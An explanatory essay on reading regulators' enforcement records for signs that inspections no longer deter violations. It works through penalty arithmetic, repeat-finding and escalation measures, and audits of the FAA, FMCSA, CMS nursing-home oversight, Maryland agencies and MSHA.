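# Enforcement-record indicators that monitoring has stopped deterring

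## How monitoring deters and what an enforcement record contains

Governments regulate many industries by setting rules and then checking whether firms follow them. The check is an inspection, though some regulators call it a survey, examination or review. A finding is a violation that the inspector records and the firm has to correct. It can lead to a warning, a fine, a lawsuit or the loss of a license. Inspectors cannot watch every firm all the time, so regulators depend on firms complying when no inspector is present. US environmental law alone covers approximately 40 million public and private entities, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Resource Constraints, Leadership Decisions, and Workforce Culture Led to a Decline* (2021), an audit of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

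Deterrence means that firms comply because they expect consequences if they don't. A regulator's enforcement credibility is the degree to which regulated firms expect a violation to bring a consequence that matters to them. Credibility can fall even while inspections continue, if firms notice that little happens after a finding and adjust. Regulators don't record what firms expect, but they do record their own actions, including whom they inspected, what they found, how much they fined and when they closed the case. Auditors search this enforcement record for signs that monitoring has stopped deterring.

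### The expected penalty

The standard model comes from economics. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated an offense as a choice that a person makes when the expected gain exceeds the expected cost. Applied to a firm, the cost side is

expected penalty = d × s × F / (1 + r)^T

where d is the detection rate (the share of actual violations that inspections find), s is the chance that the regulator sanctions a violation it has detected, F is the final penalty, T is the delay in years before the firm pays, and r is the yearly rate at which the firm discounts future money.

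Suppose that skipping a required safety test saves a firm $1 million. Inspectors detect three in ten such violations, the regulator sanctions half of those, and the fine is $4 million. The expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.5 × $4 million, or $0.6 million, so the firm gains by skipping the test even though the fine is four times what it saves. If the firm pays three years later and discounts at 10% a year, the expected penalty falls to about $0.45 million. To deter the firm by raising the fine alone, the regulator would need a fine of about $6.7 million with immediate payment, or about $8.9 million with the three-year delay. With the delay, doubling the detection rate would not be enough either, because the expected penalty would still be only $0.9 million. Since the chances of detection and sanction are multiplied together, a regulator that rarely sanctions the violations it finds gains little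 from hiring more inspectors.

The indicators that auditors compute from enforcement records bear on different parts of this formula.

| Indicator | Definition | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of actual violations that inspections find | d |
| Escalation rate | Share of cases qualifying for stronger action in which the regulator took it | s, for the more serious cases |
| Penalty ratio | Penalties divided by violations found in the same period | s if the auditor counts penalties; s × F if the auditor adds up the money |
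| Penalty reduction | Fall from the penalty first proposed to the penalty finally imposed | F |
| Time to close | Time from recording a finding to verified correction or final resolution | T, in part |
| No-admission settlement | Agreement that ends a case without the firm admitting the alleged violation | F, where an admission would have brought further costs |
| Recurrence rate | Share of firms or findings with a repeat finding within a stated period | None; it is an outcome |

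With 100 violations like the one in the example, inspectors would find 30 and the regulator would sanction 15, for a total of $60 million. The penalty ratio is 0.5 by count, or $2 million per violation found. The other 70 violations aren't in the record, so calculating the $0.6 million that the firm faces from the $2 million requires an estimate of d from another source. Time to close is also an imperfect measure of T, because it starts when inspectors find the violation, which may be much older.

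Repeat findings are an outcome of the deterrence calculation. They are evidence of what firms did after an earlier finding, given the combined effect of all the terms and the cost of complying. An auditor therefore cannot tell from a high recurrence rate which term is weak. The rate can also rise because inspectors have become better at finding violations.

The formula leaves out other influences on compliance. Managers care about their reputation with neighbors and customers, some comply out of duty, and others break rules they have never understood. Alm and Shimshack's *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance*, which draws on pollution, safety and tax research, concludes that inspections and sanctions deter violations but do not fully explain how firms behave.

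### Specific and general deterrence

A fine can deter the firm that pays it (specific deterrence) or firms that only hear about it (general deterrence). Most measurements of both effects come from pollution control, where many plants must report their own discharges every month and researchers can compare those reports with the dates of inspections and fines. Shimshack reviewed this work for the EPA in *Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance* (2007). Magat and Viscusi found evidence of specific deterrence in an early study of 77 pulp and paper mills, where an inspection cut a mill's average discharge of one common pollutant by as much as 20% in the following quarter.

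The central result on general deterrence comes from *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005), which followed 217 large pulp and paper mills in 23 regulatory jurisdictions from 1988 to 1996. After a regulator fined one mill, the statewide violation rate fell by about two-thirds over the next year, and the other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined one. Nonmonetary sanctions, such as formal notices of noncompliance, had no detectable effect, and an additional inspection reduced violations much less than an additional fine. The data contain only 24 fines, all in one industry, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Its direction is better supported, since *The Effectiveness of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement* (Gray and Shimshack, 2011) found both specific and general deterrence consistently across the literature.

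General deterrence fades over time and has limited geographic reach. Shimshack reports that the two-thirds drop shrank to about 27% in the second year after a fine. Gray and Shadbegian studied plants around three large cities and found that inspections improved compliance at neighboring plants only within the same state. When Oregon's environmental agency surveyed 450 companies, the small ones were much less likely to react to enforcement elsewhere, partly because they did not know about it. Feinstein found neither kind of deterrence from safety sanctions at 17 nuclear generators, but each of those plants had a resident inspector, so a sanction could add less.

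### Belief and evidence

Firms judge whether enforcement is credible from incomplete information. In a survey by Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan of 233 firms in eight industries, 89% of respondents could recall some enforcement action against another firm and 63% had done something in response, but they often could not recall the size of the penalty. Managers who don't remember the penalty are not computing d × s × F, and for many of them a fine against another firm was a reminder to check their own plant.

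The mill data illustrate how far beliefs about enforcement can differ from the enforcement record. Shimshack and Ward counted 423 violations against those 24 fines, which averaged $48,000. That is about one fine for every 18 violations, or roughly $2,700 per violation. The mills reported most of their violations themselves, so low detection cannot explain the low figure. Although $2,700 is very little for a large paper mill, compliance was generally high, and a single fine improved it across a whole state. Presumably the mills read a fine as a sign of what the regulator might do next (the largest was $600,000), which an average over past cases does not capture.

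Researchers disagree about whether firms respond more to the threat of enforcement or to enforcement itself. Keohane, Mansur and Voynov studied 249 power plants at a time when the government was suing over plant upgrades made without permits. Plants that were likely to be sued cut their sulfur dioxide emissions, and the lawsuits themselves led to little further reduction. Gray and Deily had found nearly the reverse among 41 steelmakers in the 1980s, where actual inspections and enforcement actions improved compliance and the predicted threat of them had little visible effect. If the power-plant result is more typical, a regulator may have few penalties on file because firms expect it to enforce the rules, though it may also have few because everyone ignores it. An auditor can therefore use the record as evidence of the regulator's credibility, but has to argue for that inference.

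### One violation, from inspection to closure

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, pilots and repair stations, provides a good example of how a case moves. *Aviation Safety* (2004), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, describes the process in detail. An inspector who has evidence of a violation writes a report and recommends an action. The alleged violator, the type of violation and the recommendation go into a national database. Managers can then issue an administrative action (a warning notice or a letter of correction), close the case with no action, or recommend a legal sanction such as a fine or the suspension of an operating certificate.

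Only the legal sanctions go to the FAA's lawyers, who decide the amount. The firm may pay at once or ask for an informal conference, after which the FAA may change the penalty. The firm can then appeal to an administrative law judge. From 1993 to 2003, the years GAO examined, cases with fines of $50,000 or more generally went to the Department of Justice if the FAA and the firm could not settle.

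So a single violation may have several penalty figures: the inspector's, the managers' and the amount the firm ends up owing. Anyone calculating a penalty reduction has to say which figure counts as the first proposal. GAO used the managers' figure. Other regulators name the steps differently, but a complete record would contain roughly the following.

| Step | Dates | Amounts and other entries |
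|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Visit; start of the violation, if known | Type and scope of the inspection |
| Finding | Date recorded; deadline for correction | Rule broken, severity, earlier findings at the same firm |
| Proposed penalty | Notice to the firm | Amount proposed, and by whom |
| Contest or settlement | Conference, appeal, court referral, agreement | Revised amounts; whether the firm admits the violation |
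| Final penalty | Order; payment | Amount imposed; amount collected |
| Correction | Firm's report; regulator's verification | Cost of the required work |
| Closure | Closing date | Reason for closing, including "no action" |

Real enforcement records have gaps. GAO could not verify why FAA lawyers had lowered penalties because the database did not consistently include the reasons. Officials said the comment field was too small. The FAA also regularly deleted the names of individual violators from the national database, so inspectors deciding on a sanction lacked the violator's full history. An auditor looking for repeat findings against individual pilots or mechanics would have the same problem.

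Even a complete entry can leave F unclear. In a 2018 settlement described by the EPA Office of Inspector General, the pipeline company MarkWest Energy Partners agreed to pay a civil penalty of $610,000, spend an estimated $2.6 million on equipment to cut its emissions, and carry out environmental projects worth $2.4 million. A press release could give the total as $5.6 million. But to the extent that the law already required the equipment, the $2.6 million is the cost of complying late, and it deters far less than a fine of the same size would.

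Fewer inspections also lead to fewer cases later, and then to fewer penalties, which is why the EPA's auditors treat inspection counts as a leading indicator and penalty amounts as a lagging one. Penalty totals can look normal for some time after a regulator has stopped inspecting firms.

### Who audits the regulator

An oversight audit is a check on the regulator itself. In the US federal government, inspectors general and GAO do most of these audits. An inspector general is an independent auditor and investigator attached to a single agency, while GAO can examine many. State comptrollers and auditors do similar work on state regulators, as do courts of auditors in the European Union and several of its member countries.

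These bodies have access to records that outside researchers lack. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 5*, an inspector general has a right to timely access to all records available to the agency that relate to its programs, and only a statute that expressly mentions inspectors general can narrow that right. The public mostly sees annual totals and selected dashboards. For its 2021 audit, the EPA's inspector general drew case data from the agency's internal dashboard and surveyed 2,462 enforcement staff and managers, of whom 911 replied. But access to the agency's records could not provide data on noncompliance rates or informal actions such as warning letters, because the EPA did not measure them.

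Auditors in the United States must also follow up on their earlier findings. The head of an agency has six months to decide how to respond to an inspector general's audit and 12 months from the report to finish the work. If the agency misses the second deadline, the inspector general must list the matter in every semiannual report to Congress until the work is done. In December 2022, Congress extended this reporting duty from significant recommendations to all earlier recommendations that remain uncompleted. Under the U.S. Code, a decision by management that no action is necessary counts as final action, so an item can leave the list without the agency changing anything.

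Professional standards add a second, looser duty. The current edition of GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), which auditors call the Yellow Book, applies to performance audits that began on or after December 15, 2025. In the 2007 edition, the chapter *Field Work Standards for Performance Audits* already required auditors to consider the results of earlier audits when planning a new one, if those results related directly to its objectives. Under this requirement, auditors revisit old findings only when they audit the same subject again. For example, GAO recommended in 1998 that the FAA improve its databases. When GAO returned for its 2004 audit, it found that the FAA had rewritten its guidance on which cases to prioritize but had not revised the enforcement database.

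A separate law, the GAO-IG Act, requires agencies to report their open recommendations from GAO and inspectors general in the budget documents they send to Congress. In *Disclosing Oversight Recommendations*, the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, checked 19 major agencies and found that four were complying in full by fiscal year 2022.

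## Repeat findings

A repeat finding is a finding of the same kind, at the same firm, after the regulator recorded an earlier one or declared it corrected. The firm knows the rule and has experienced the consequences of breaking it, so a repeat violation means those consequences did not change its behavior for long. Repeat findings are therefore more direct evidence about specific deterrence than a count of fines or inspections, although a firm may also break the rule again because it lacks the staff or money to comply.

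Auditors calculate the recurrence rate for either findings or firms. They also measure how often and how quickly a firm falls out of compliance.

| Measure | Calculation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of findings that repeat | Repeat findings ÷ all findings in the same period | Rises when new findings become rarer, even if repeats do not increase |
| Share of firms with a repeat | Firms with at least one repeat in the look-back period ÷ firms with an earlier finding and at least one later inspection | Too low if the auditor includes firms that nobody inspected again |
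| Cycles in and out of compliance | Number of separate periods of noncompliance at a firm over a fixed number of years | Favors firms that never correct their violations |
| Time to recurrence | Date of the next finding minus the date on which the regulator accepted the correction | Leaves out firms that have not relapsed, and depends on how often inspectors visit |

The cycle count can understate prolonged noncompliance. A firm that stays out of compliance for six years has one period of noncompliance, while a firm that corrects its violations and relapses every year over the same period has six.

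### What counts as the same kind, and how far back

All four measures depend on what the auditor treats as the same kind of violation and on how far back the auditor looks. These choices matter in US trucking regulation, where a 1999 law requires the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) to impose the maximum fine on truck and bus companies that show a pattern of serious violations or repeat the same or a related one. According to Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Tightens Rules on Fines* (2009), FMCSA took both phrases to mean three such violations within six years.

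GAO's *Motor Carrier Safety* (2007) criticized this reading. According to Transport Topics' *FMCSA Fails to Issue Maximum Fines For High-Risk Carriers, GAO Says*, the law calls for the maximum fine after a second violation of the same regulation, and GAO held that violations of several regulations can also form a pattern. FMCSA announced in 2009 that it was tightening its standards.

A company that breaks the rules on drivers' working hours in 2001 and 2005, and the rules on drug testing in 2003, is not a repeat offender under FMCSA's old reading, because it has not broken the same regulation three times. If two violations of one regulation are enough, the 2005 violation is a repeat. With a three-year look-back period it no longer counts, because the two working-hours violations are four years apart. If any serious violation counts as the same kind, the 2003 and 2005 violations are both repeats,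 even with the three-year period.

The count of repeat findings also depends on the standard of evidence. FleetOwner's *DOT chides FMCSA on repeat violators* reports that an audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general found 533 companies that had repeatedly violated the rules on working hours or on drugs and alcohol between 2000 and 2004. Only 33 of them (6%) received the maximum penalty. Inspectors had not fully documented many of the violations, and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) excluded undocumented violations when it looked for a pattern.

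A repeat violation also goes unrecorded unless an inspector returns. FMCSA discouraged follow-up reviews within 12 months because it reasoned that safety improvements take time to show. GAO tracked 7,471 companies that FMCSA had rated "conditional" (below satisfactory, but still allowed to operate) in fiscal years 2002 through 2004. About a third of them had no follow-up review within two years. An auditor who divides the number of repeat violators by all 7,471 companies in effect assumes that this third complied.

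FMCSA also limited some follow-up reviews to the areas where the company had failed before. Inspectors on these reviews can find the old violation again but are unlikely to find a new one elsewhere, which raises the share of findings that are repeats.

### The 63 nursing homes

GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2007) applied several of these measures to the same group of firms. State agencies inspect US nursing homes under contract to the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the two large public health insurance programs. Inspectors grade each finding from A to L. A finding at D or above puts the home out of compliance, and one at G or above means a resident suffered actual harm or faced "immediate jeopardy", the risk of death or serious injury.

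In 1998 and 1999, GAO reported a "yo-yo" pattern in which homes corrected violations just in time to avoid a sanction and then relapsed. CMS responded with a policy of immediate sanctions for homes that repeatedly harmed residents. To see whether the policy had worked, GAO followed up on the 74 homes from its 1999 report. It dropped 11 that had closed before or soon after fiscal year 2000 began and examined records for fiscal years 2000 through 2005 for the other 63, which were in California, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Texas.

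| Result over the six years | Homes | Share of the 63 |
|---|---|---|
| Out of compliance two or more times | 31 | 49% |
| Out of compliance four or more times | 19 | 30% |
| Out of compliance seven or more times | 8 | 13% |
| Out of compliance two or more times, with actual harm or worse every time | 19 | 30% |
| Met CMS's own test for repeated harm at least once | 27 | 43% |
| Met that test more than once | 18 | 29% |

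The two groups of 19 are not necessarily the same homes. The recurrence rate for these homes ranges from 13% to 49%, depending on the definition. All 31 homes in the top row had harmed residents in at least one period of noncompliance, and they relapsed even after CMS had put sanctions into effect.

Homes that relapsed had been in compliance for a median of 133 days, and for 60 days or less in 28% of cases. State officials told GAO that the improvements from a sanction might last about six months.

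One Michigan home went out of compliance nine times, for a total of 1,060 days, nearly half of the six years. Inspectors found actual harm or worse in every period. CMS fined the home each time and, in eight of the nine periods, also stopped paying for new admissions. The home was still open in November 2006. A low chance of sanction does not easily explain this record, since CMS imposed a sanction every time. Either the sanctions cost less than lasting compliance would have, or the managers were unable to run the home properly however much they spent.

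GAO chose the 63 homes in its 1999 report because they had serious or sustained problems, and it warned that they do not represent nursing homes in the four states or in the country. "Almost half" therefore describes relapse among homes with bad records. GAO considered the results illustrative of how regulators respond to such homes. The audit also had no comparison group of similar homes that were not sanctioned, so it cannot show how much worse the 63 would have been without sanctions.

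The average number of serious findings per home fell from about 1.8 in the first three years to 0.7 in the last three, a steeper drop than the national one, from 0.8 to 0.5. GAO was reluctant to credit better care because some of the worst homes had closed and because it had reported since 1998 that state inspectors missed serious problems. Federal re-inspections can help test whether they do. In fiscal year 2005, the share of homes with a serious finding ranged from about 4% in Florida to 44% in Connecticut, and GAO thought inconsistent inspections were a more likely reason for such gaps than real differences in care.

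### From 444 findings of harm to 69 cases

Over the six years, inspectors recorded 444 findings of actual harm or worse at 47 of the 63 homes. A home qualified for an immediate sanction when inspectors found harm on successive inspections, which officials called a "double G" after the lowest grade for actual harm. GAO counted 69 double Gs, at 27 homes. It found no record that CMS had imposed a sanction for 15 of the 69 (22%).

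Part of the drop from 444 to 69 comes from a difference in units. An inspector can record several findings of harm in one visit, while each double G is a pair of inspections, so even a policy without exceptions would have produced fewer than 444 cases. GAO also found rules in the policy that let homes with very poor records escape, and it thought these might explain part of the gap.

Under one rule, a home had to return to compliance between two findings of harm for the second to trigger an immediate sanction. A home that harmed a resident, failed to correct the problem and harmed another resident two weeks later might therefore escape the immediate sanction it would have received if it had corrected the first problem. CMS officials said they wanted to give homes a chance to correct their violations, and that homes could otherwise get caught in endless double Gs. At one Pennsylvania home,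 seven inspections within nine months of 2000 produced 19 findings of harm, but only two pairs of inspections qualified for an immediate sanction.

A routine inspection without a finding of harm also cleared the home's record. Inspectors following up a complaint found harm at a Michigan home in January 2000 and again in November, but the two findings did not count as a double G because a routine inspection in February had found no harm. CMS defended this rule by saying that routine inspections are comprehensive and regular. That defense depends on the inspections detecting harm, and GAO had repeatedly found that they missed serious problems.

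The policy also did not distinguish between one finding of harm and many. CMS fined one Michigan home $350 a day after an inspection that had one finding of harm, and $200 a day after another inspection that had six. It stopped payments for new admissions both times.

The records were also incomplete because California investigated most complaints under its own licensing law and generally did not record the results as federal findings. The 10 California homes in the sample accounted for 4% of the double Gs, while the 16 Michigan homes accounted for 52%.

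These rules would also distort any recurrence rate an auditor based on them, because a home would look better the longer it left its violations uncorrected. After one inspection found harm at the Pennsylvania home, six later inspections did too. That makes six repeats by a simple count, but two by CMS's definition.

### What a sanction cost, and when

For violations short of immediate jeopardy, CMS could fine a home between $50 and $3,000 a day. The median fine was $500 a day in fiscal years 2000 through 2002 and $350 in the following three years. One CMS official told GAO that the agency generally hesitated to fine homes more than $200 a day, partly for fear of bankrupting them. The official also said the fines were not enough to "make nursing homes take notice".

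The fall in the median fine is good evidence that CMS kept to the bottom of its range in ordinary cases, but weaker evidence that fines were becoming cheaper overall, because the audit also found increases. The median fine for immediate jeopardy rose from $3,050 to $5,050 a day, and the share of imposed fines that took effect rose from 32% in the late 1990s to 86%. The homes also paid more in total in the second three years ($617,552 on 54 fines) than in the first ($534,527 on 93), though Michigan accounted for much of that increase. The average payment per fine roughly doubled.

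Delay affected the two main sanctions differently. A fine could run from the first day of noncompliance, and about 98% of the fines for double Gs took effect on or before the day of the inspection. But a home that appealed didn't have to pay until the appeal was over. One Michigan home paid a $21,600 fine more than two years after the inspection. At the 10% discount rate used earlier for the skipped safety test, a delay that long reduces the present value of the fine by about a fifth. This weakens deterrence, but less than setting the daily fine at an eighth of the maximum does.

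CMS could not backdate a denial of payment for new admissions. It generally had to give 15 days' notice, and a home that corrected its violations before the denial took effect avoided it. In 60% of cases, the denial took effect 31 to 60 days after the inspection. CMS could have acted faster, but 64% of the denials it imposed were mandatory ones, which give homes three months to comply. Here the delay reduced the chance of any sanction (s in the formula) as well as postponing it.

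The most severe sanction was expulsion from Medicare and Medicaid. Outside Texas, where the records were less clear, CMS notified the homes of 118 mandatory terminations, giving them six months each time to correct the violations. None of these terminations took effect. Across all four states, CMS expelled two of the 63 homes for poor care. Officials worried about the trauma of moving frail residents and about access to other homes nearby. Those are good reasons to avoid expelling a home, but a manager who had already received several termination notices had little cause to fear another.

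CMS acted on many of GAO's recommendations. It issued guidance on the size of fines, linked its data systems for complaints and enforcement, and began to publish sanctions. But GAO closed its recommendation to revise the immediate-sanctions policy as not implemented, after CMS said in 2015 that it planned no further action. CMS also declined to use faster payment denials more or to tighten its criteria for expulsion.

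### Relapse after special oversight

Nearly two decades later, another oversight audit found the same pattern under much closer supervision. *CMS’s Special Focus Facility Program for Nursing Homes* (2025), by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, examined an 88-place program for the worst homes in each state. Inspectors visit these homes at least every six months, about twice as often as other homes. A home graduates after two consecutive routine inspections without a serious finding, as long as no complaint inspection in between produces one.

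The program graduated 495 homes between 2013 and 2022, and 318 of them (64%) had another serious finding within three years. Of those 318, 38% had a finding of immediate jeopardy and 22% had one of abuse. State agencies put 17 graduates back into the program, one of them twice. CMS officials spoke of "yo-yo" noncompliance.

The 64% is a share of homes with a three-year look-back period, and "same kind" means a similar level of seriousness, whichever rule the home broke. The threshold for most findings is grade F, lower than the G that GAO used, so the figure can't be compared directly with GAO's 49%. If anything, it understates relapse among graduates, because some of the homes without a new serious finding had not yet completed their three years, and CMS suspended most routine inspections for several months in 2020. But a program that selects homes at their worst will see some of them improve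 for a while by chance and then slip back.

The reason homes relapsed is less clear, but two facts are consistent with weak deterrence. Fines, with a median of $9,750, made up more than half of the sanctions that homes received while in the program, and HHS OIG doubted that fines alone produce lasting compliance. CMS also did not impose a stronger sanction than before in a quarter of the cases where its policy required one.

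But homes that kept their improvements also provided more nursing care three years after graduating, at 3.87 hours per resident per day against 3.56 in homes that had relapsed. Low staffing may have left the relapsed homes unable to comply, or they may have cut staff once the extra inspections ended. One state agency suggested the second explanation when it said that managers may pull back on improvements after graduation. Distinguishing the two would require comparing staffing data from before and after graduation with the dates of the new findings.

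CMS now tracks graduates for three years and may take stronger action against those that relapse, under a policy it announced in October 2022 and revised in January 2026. The audit covered too little of the time under this policy to judge its results.

### Maryland's repeat findings

The share of findings that repeat is the usual measure where auditors return to the same bodies on a regular schedule. Maryland's Office of Legislative Audits reviews most state agencies every three to four years. In its 2025 audits, 34% of compliance findings repeated findings from earlier audits, up from 27% in 2022 and 2023, according to the Southern Maryland Chronicle. The deputy auditor told legislators that the office had not seen such high percentages since just before 2010. About one in ten of the repeats had appeared in at least two earlier audits.

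These findings are against state agencies, so they show whether agencies act on audits. They don't show how private firms respond to fines. The auditors recommend a correction, and the agency has to carry it out. The legislative auditor, Brian Tanen, thought staff vacancies had contributed to the repeat findings, but also complained that the agencies were simply not making the changes.

The increase in the share of repeat findings is hard to interpret because the total number of findings fell over the same years. If auditors recorded 1,000 findings in 2022, including 270 repeats, and the total then fell to about 794 while the repeats stayed at 270, the share would rise from 27% to 34%. Agencies would have become better at avoiding new problems and no worse at fixing old ones. The news report doesn't give the totals, so it is impossible to tell how much of the increase came from the falling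 total. The persistence of old problems is harder to explain away, because the three or four years between audits give agencies ample time to correct a finding.

### Whether the data system can recognize a repeat

Maryland's auditors can count repeat findings because they compare each new audit with the last. A regulator with thousands of findings needs a database that can make this comparison. DOT OIG's *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), which examined how the FAA supervises Boeing's aircraft factories, found that the agency's enforcement database could not readily do so.

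FAA guidance requires inspectors to take administrative or legal action when a violation repeats. To decide whether a violation is a repeat, they must compare the regulation, the location or system, the cause and the earlier correction. This test defines "same kind" more carefully than the trucking or nursing-home rules do. Inspectors can enter all four items in the database, but it has no way to find earlier cases that share them, and much of the information is in attached files instead of data fields. Inspectors therefore rely on memory to identify repeats at a company that had nearly 1,100 cases in fiscal years 2021 through 2023.

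The FAA also asks inspectors to label each finding as isolated or systemic, using definitions that DOT OIG called vague and circular. Of 107 findings on inspection and testing at the 737 factory in those three years, inspectors labeled three as systemic. They labeled a fault in a set of work instructions as isolated, although Boeing used the same instructions on every aircraft. In February 2023 an inspector recorded five findings on handling and storage in a single audit and labeled all five as isolated, so the FAA did not require Boeing to look for a root cause.

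Although a "systemic" label is not the same as a repeat finding, the 107 findings show how much the count of repeats depends on what "same kind" means. At least 106 are repeats if it means the same subject at the same factory, but the number could be far smaller if it means the same cause, after a correction that should have removed it. The FAA's database offers no easy way to work out that smaller number. DOT OIG reports that problems with tool control and with debris left in aircraft kept coming back, while inspectors treated similar cases as separate and let Boeing correct them one by one. It did not calculate a recurrence rate for Boeing, and its audit is not evidence that the company had stopped fearing the FAA.

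The database for planning inspections records a manufacturing process only when an inspector finds something wrong with it, so the FAA can't tell which of the more than 6,800 final-assembly processes for the 737 and 787 its inspectors have checked and found no problems with. It therefore can't calculate how often inspections of a process lead to a finding, or tell whether a process that failed once has since passed.

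The FAA agreed to clarify the two labels and to assess whether its enforcement database can flag possible repeats. Under the system DOT OIG described, anyone calculating a recurrence rate for Boeing would have to read the case files and match the causes by hand.

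## Whether repeat findings lead to stronger action

When a firm repeats a violation, the regulator can usually respond more strongly than it did the first time, such as with a larger fine, a formal order or a shutdown. The escalation rate is the share of qualifying cases in which it does.

Based on GAO's figures, the rate was about 78% for the nursing homes that repeatedly harmed residents. If the rate is zero, the severity of the sanction makes no difference to a firm that knows the regulator's record.

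A regulator that has never used its strongest power may still be credible. If every firm corrects its violations in time, no case qualifies for escalation, so the escalation rate is undefined and an auditor can conclude nothing from it. If 50 cases qualified and the regulator escalated none, the rate is 0%, and firms have good reason to take the threat less seriously.

A count of zero escalations is also weaker evidence that the regulator rarely escalates when few cases qualified. If nine cases qualified and the regulator escalated none, the true chance of escalation could still be as high as 28% (the upper limit at 95% confidence, treating the cases as independent). With no escalations in 89 cases, the upper limit is about 3%.

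Counting the qualifying cases isn't enough because the regulator usually sets the criteria. It can keep the count low by making the criteria narrow, and a low count may look like good compliance.

### A sanction that mines never faced

The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *In 32 Years MSHA Has Never Successfully Exercised Its Pattern of Violations* (2010) examined a power that Congress gave the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) in 1977. It applies to mines with a pattern of "significant and substantial" violations, those serious enough to contribute to a safety or health hazard. Once MSHA has notified a mine of a pattern, it can order miners out of any area affected by such a violation until the operator corrects it. Stopping work there can cost the operator far more than an ordinary fine.

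MSHA took almost 13 years to write the regulations. The final version, issued in 1990, added two restrictions that the law did not require. MSHA would warn a mine of a "potential" pattern before issuing a notice, and it would count only final citations, which an operator can no longer contest. Some commenters objected that operators would contest every serious citation to delay the sanction. MSHA answered that such an extraordinary measure required clear notice of which citations would count.

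For nearly 17 years after that, MSHA's district offices screened mines by their own methods and never issued a notice. Most district managers told the auditors that their offices had since destroyed the records, so it is impossible to tell whether no mine qualified in those years or many did and the districts took no action.

### The ten criteria

After fatal accidents at three coal mines in early 2006, MSHA decided to screen mines nationally with a computer model. Three officials, including the head of the agency, designed it by trying different combinations of criteria until they had a list of mines they thought MSHA could defend. MSHA first used the model in June 2007. To be flagged, a mine had to meet all ten criteria, most of which covered a 24-month review period.

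| | What the mine's record had to show | Final citations only? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At least 20 serious citations (10 for surface mines) | No |
| 2 | At least two elevated actions: orders for failing to correct a violation, for an "unwarrantable failure" to comply, or for imminent danger | No |
| 3 | Citations in the second year at 70% or more of the first year's number | No |
| 4 | Serious citations per 100 inspection hours at 125% or more of the national rate for similar mines | No |
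| 5 | Serious citations or elevated actions above the industry average in the last two quarters | No |
| 6 | At least two elevated actions | Yes |
| 7 | At least one serious citation for unwarrantable failure | Yes |
| 8 | At least 20 serious citations (10 for surface mines) | Yes |
| 9 | A weighted score at or above the average for similar mines | Mostly |
| 10 | At least five serious citations under the same standard in the last 12 months | Yes |

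The ninth criterion's score was the sum of a mine's serious citations and elevated actions per 100 inspection hours, with each kind of elevated action weighted by five. MSHA then raised the score by 5% to 20% for each of three rates (injuries, days lost to injuries, and serious violations) that was above the national average.

The tenth criterion, which tests for repeat findings, counts only violations of the same safety standard as the "same kind", but the 1990 regulations also allowed MSHA to find a pattern in violations of different standards that concern the same hazard. A mine with four final citations for poor ventilation and four for accumulated coal dust would not have met this criterion, even though both problems raise the risk of an explosion.

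MSHA also screened only mines in "active" status, which excluded eight other mines that met the criteria but were idle or not producing. The auditors objected because miners can still do maintenance in such mines.

### From 89 listings to no sanction

MSHA ran the model five times between June 2007 and September 2009. The table shows how many mines remained after each step. The 89 listings include some mines twice because a mine could appear in more than one screening.

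| Step | Mines | Share of the step before |
|---|---|---|
| Met all ten criteria | 89 | |
| Received a warning of a potential pattern | 68 | 76% |
| District manager recommended a pattern notice | 9 | 13% |
| Received a notice | 1 | 11% |
| Faced the sanction | 0 | 0% |

The escalation rate is zero whether the auditor divides by 89, 68 or 9, but the reasons differ at each step. Most of the fall from 68 to 9 reflects the improvement that warnings are meant to produce. A warned mine had one full inspection in which to cut its rate of serious citations by 30% or reach the national average, and most did. Dividing by 89 or 68 would therefore count successful warnings as failures to escalate.

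Six of the nine recommended mines avoided the sanction because MSHA or the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, the independent body that hears operators' appeals, changed the underlying citations. Government lawyers expected operators to challenge the sanction, so they reviewed every serious citation at the recommended mines, and MSHA downgraded enough citations at three of them to end the case. The Commission modified citations at two more before MSHA could issue a notice. It also modified citations at the one mine that received a notice, in 2008, and MSHA then did not enforce the notice. A seventh mine had a new owner, who got more time. In the other two cases, an MSHA administrator decided against a notice, citing factors such as employee training and the operator's own safety audits.

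Those last two are the clearest cases in which a mine qualified and nothing followed. The six are harder to classify. If their original citations were too severe, these mines should never have qualified. But the lawyers reviewed their citations more closely than other mines' because the sanction was so severe. Severity can thus make a regulator less likely to use a sanction, because it expects the sanction to be contested and demands stronger evidence before trying.

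### The limit on monitoring

The fall from 89 to 68 includes ten coal mines that MSHA dropped because it had limited how many it would monitor. In the fourth screening, its coal administrator told district managers to select at most one mine per field office and three per district. In the fifth, the limit was two per field office.

In *MSHA's 10-day Response to OIG's Alert Memorandum*, Main (2010) defended the staff but not the policy, which predated Main's appointment as head of MSHA. Monitoring one mine could involve weekly visits by a supervisor, meetings with the operator and a detailed review of each citation. The district with the most coal mines, in southern West Virginia, had too few staff to do this, and Main thought MSHA should have split it in two. Under the policy's limit, a mine was more likely to escape a warning if neighboring mines also had bad records.

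The ten mines provide a rough comparison group. After one inspection period, 61 of 65 warned mines (94%) had met one of the two improvement targets, against 3 of 8 mines (38%) that MSHA had left out because of the limit. The auditors excluded mines with new owners from both groups. Eight mines is a very small sample, and MSHA didn't choose them at random. But chance improvement after an unusually bad period should have helped both groups, so the gap suggests that the warning and the inspections that came with it did change behavior. Operators took the threat seriously although MSHA had never carried it out, so a zero escalation rate doesn't prove that firms have stopped expecting consequences.

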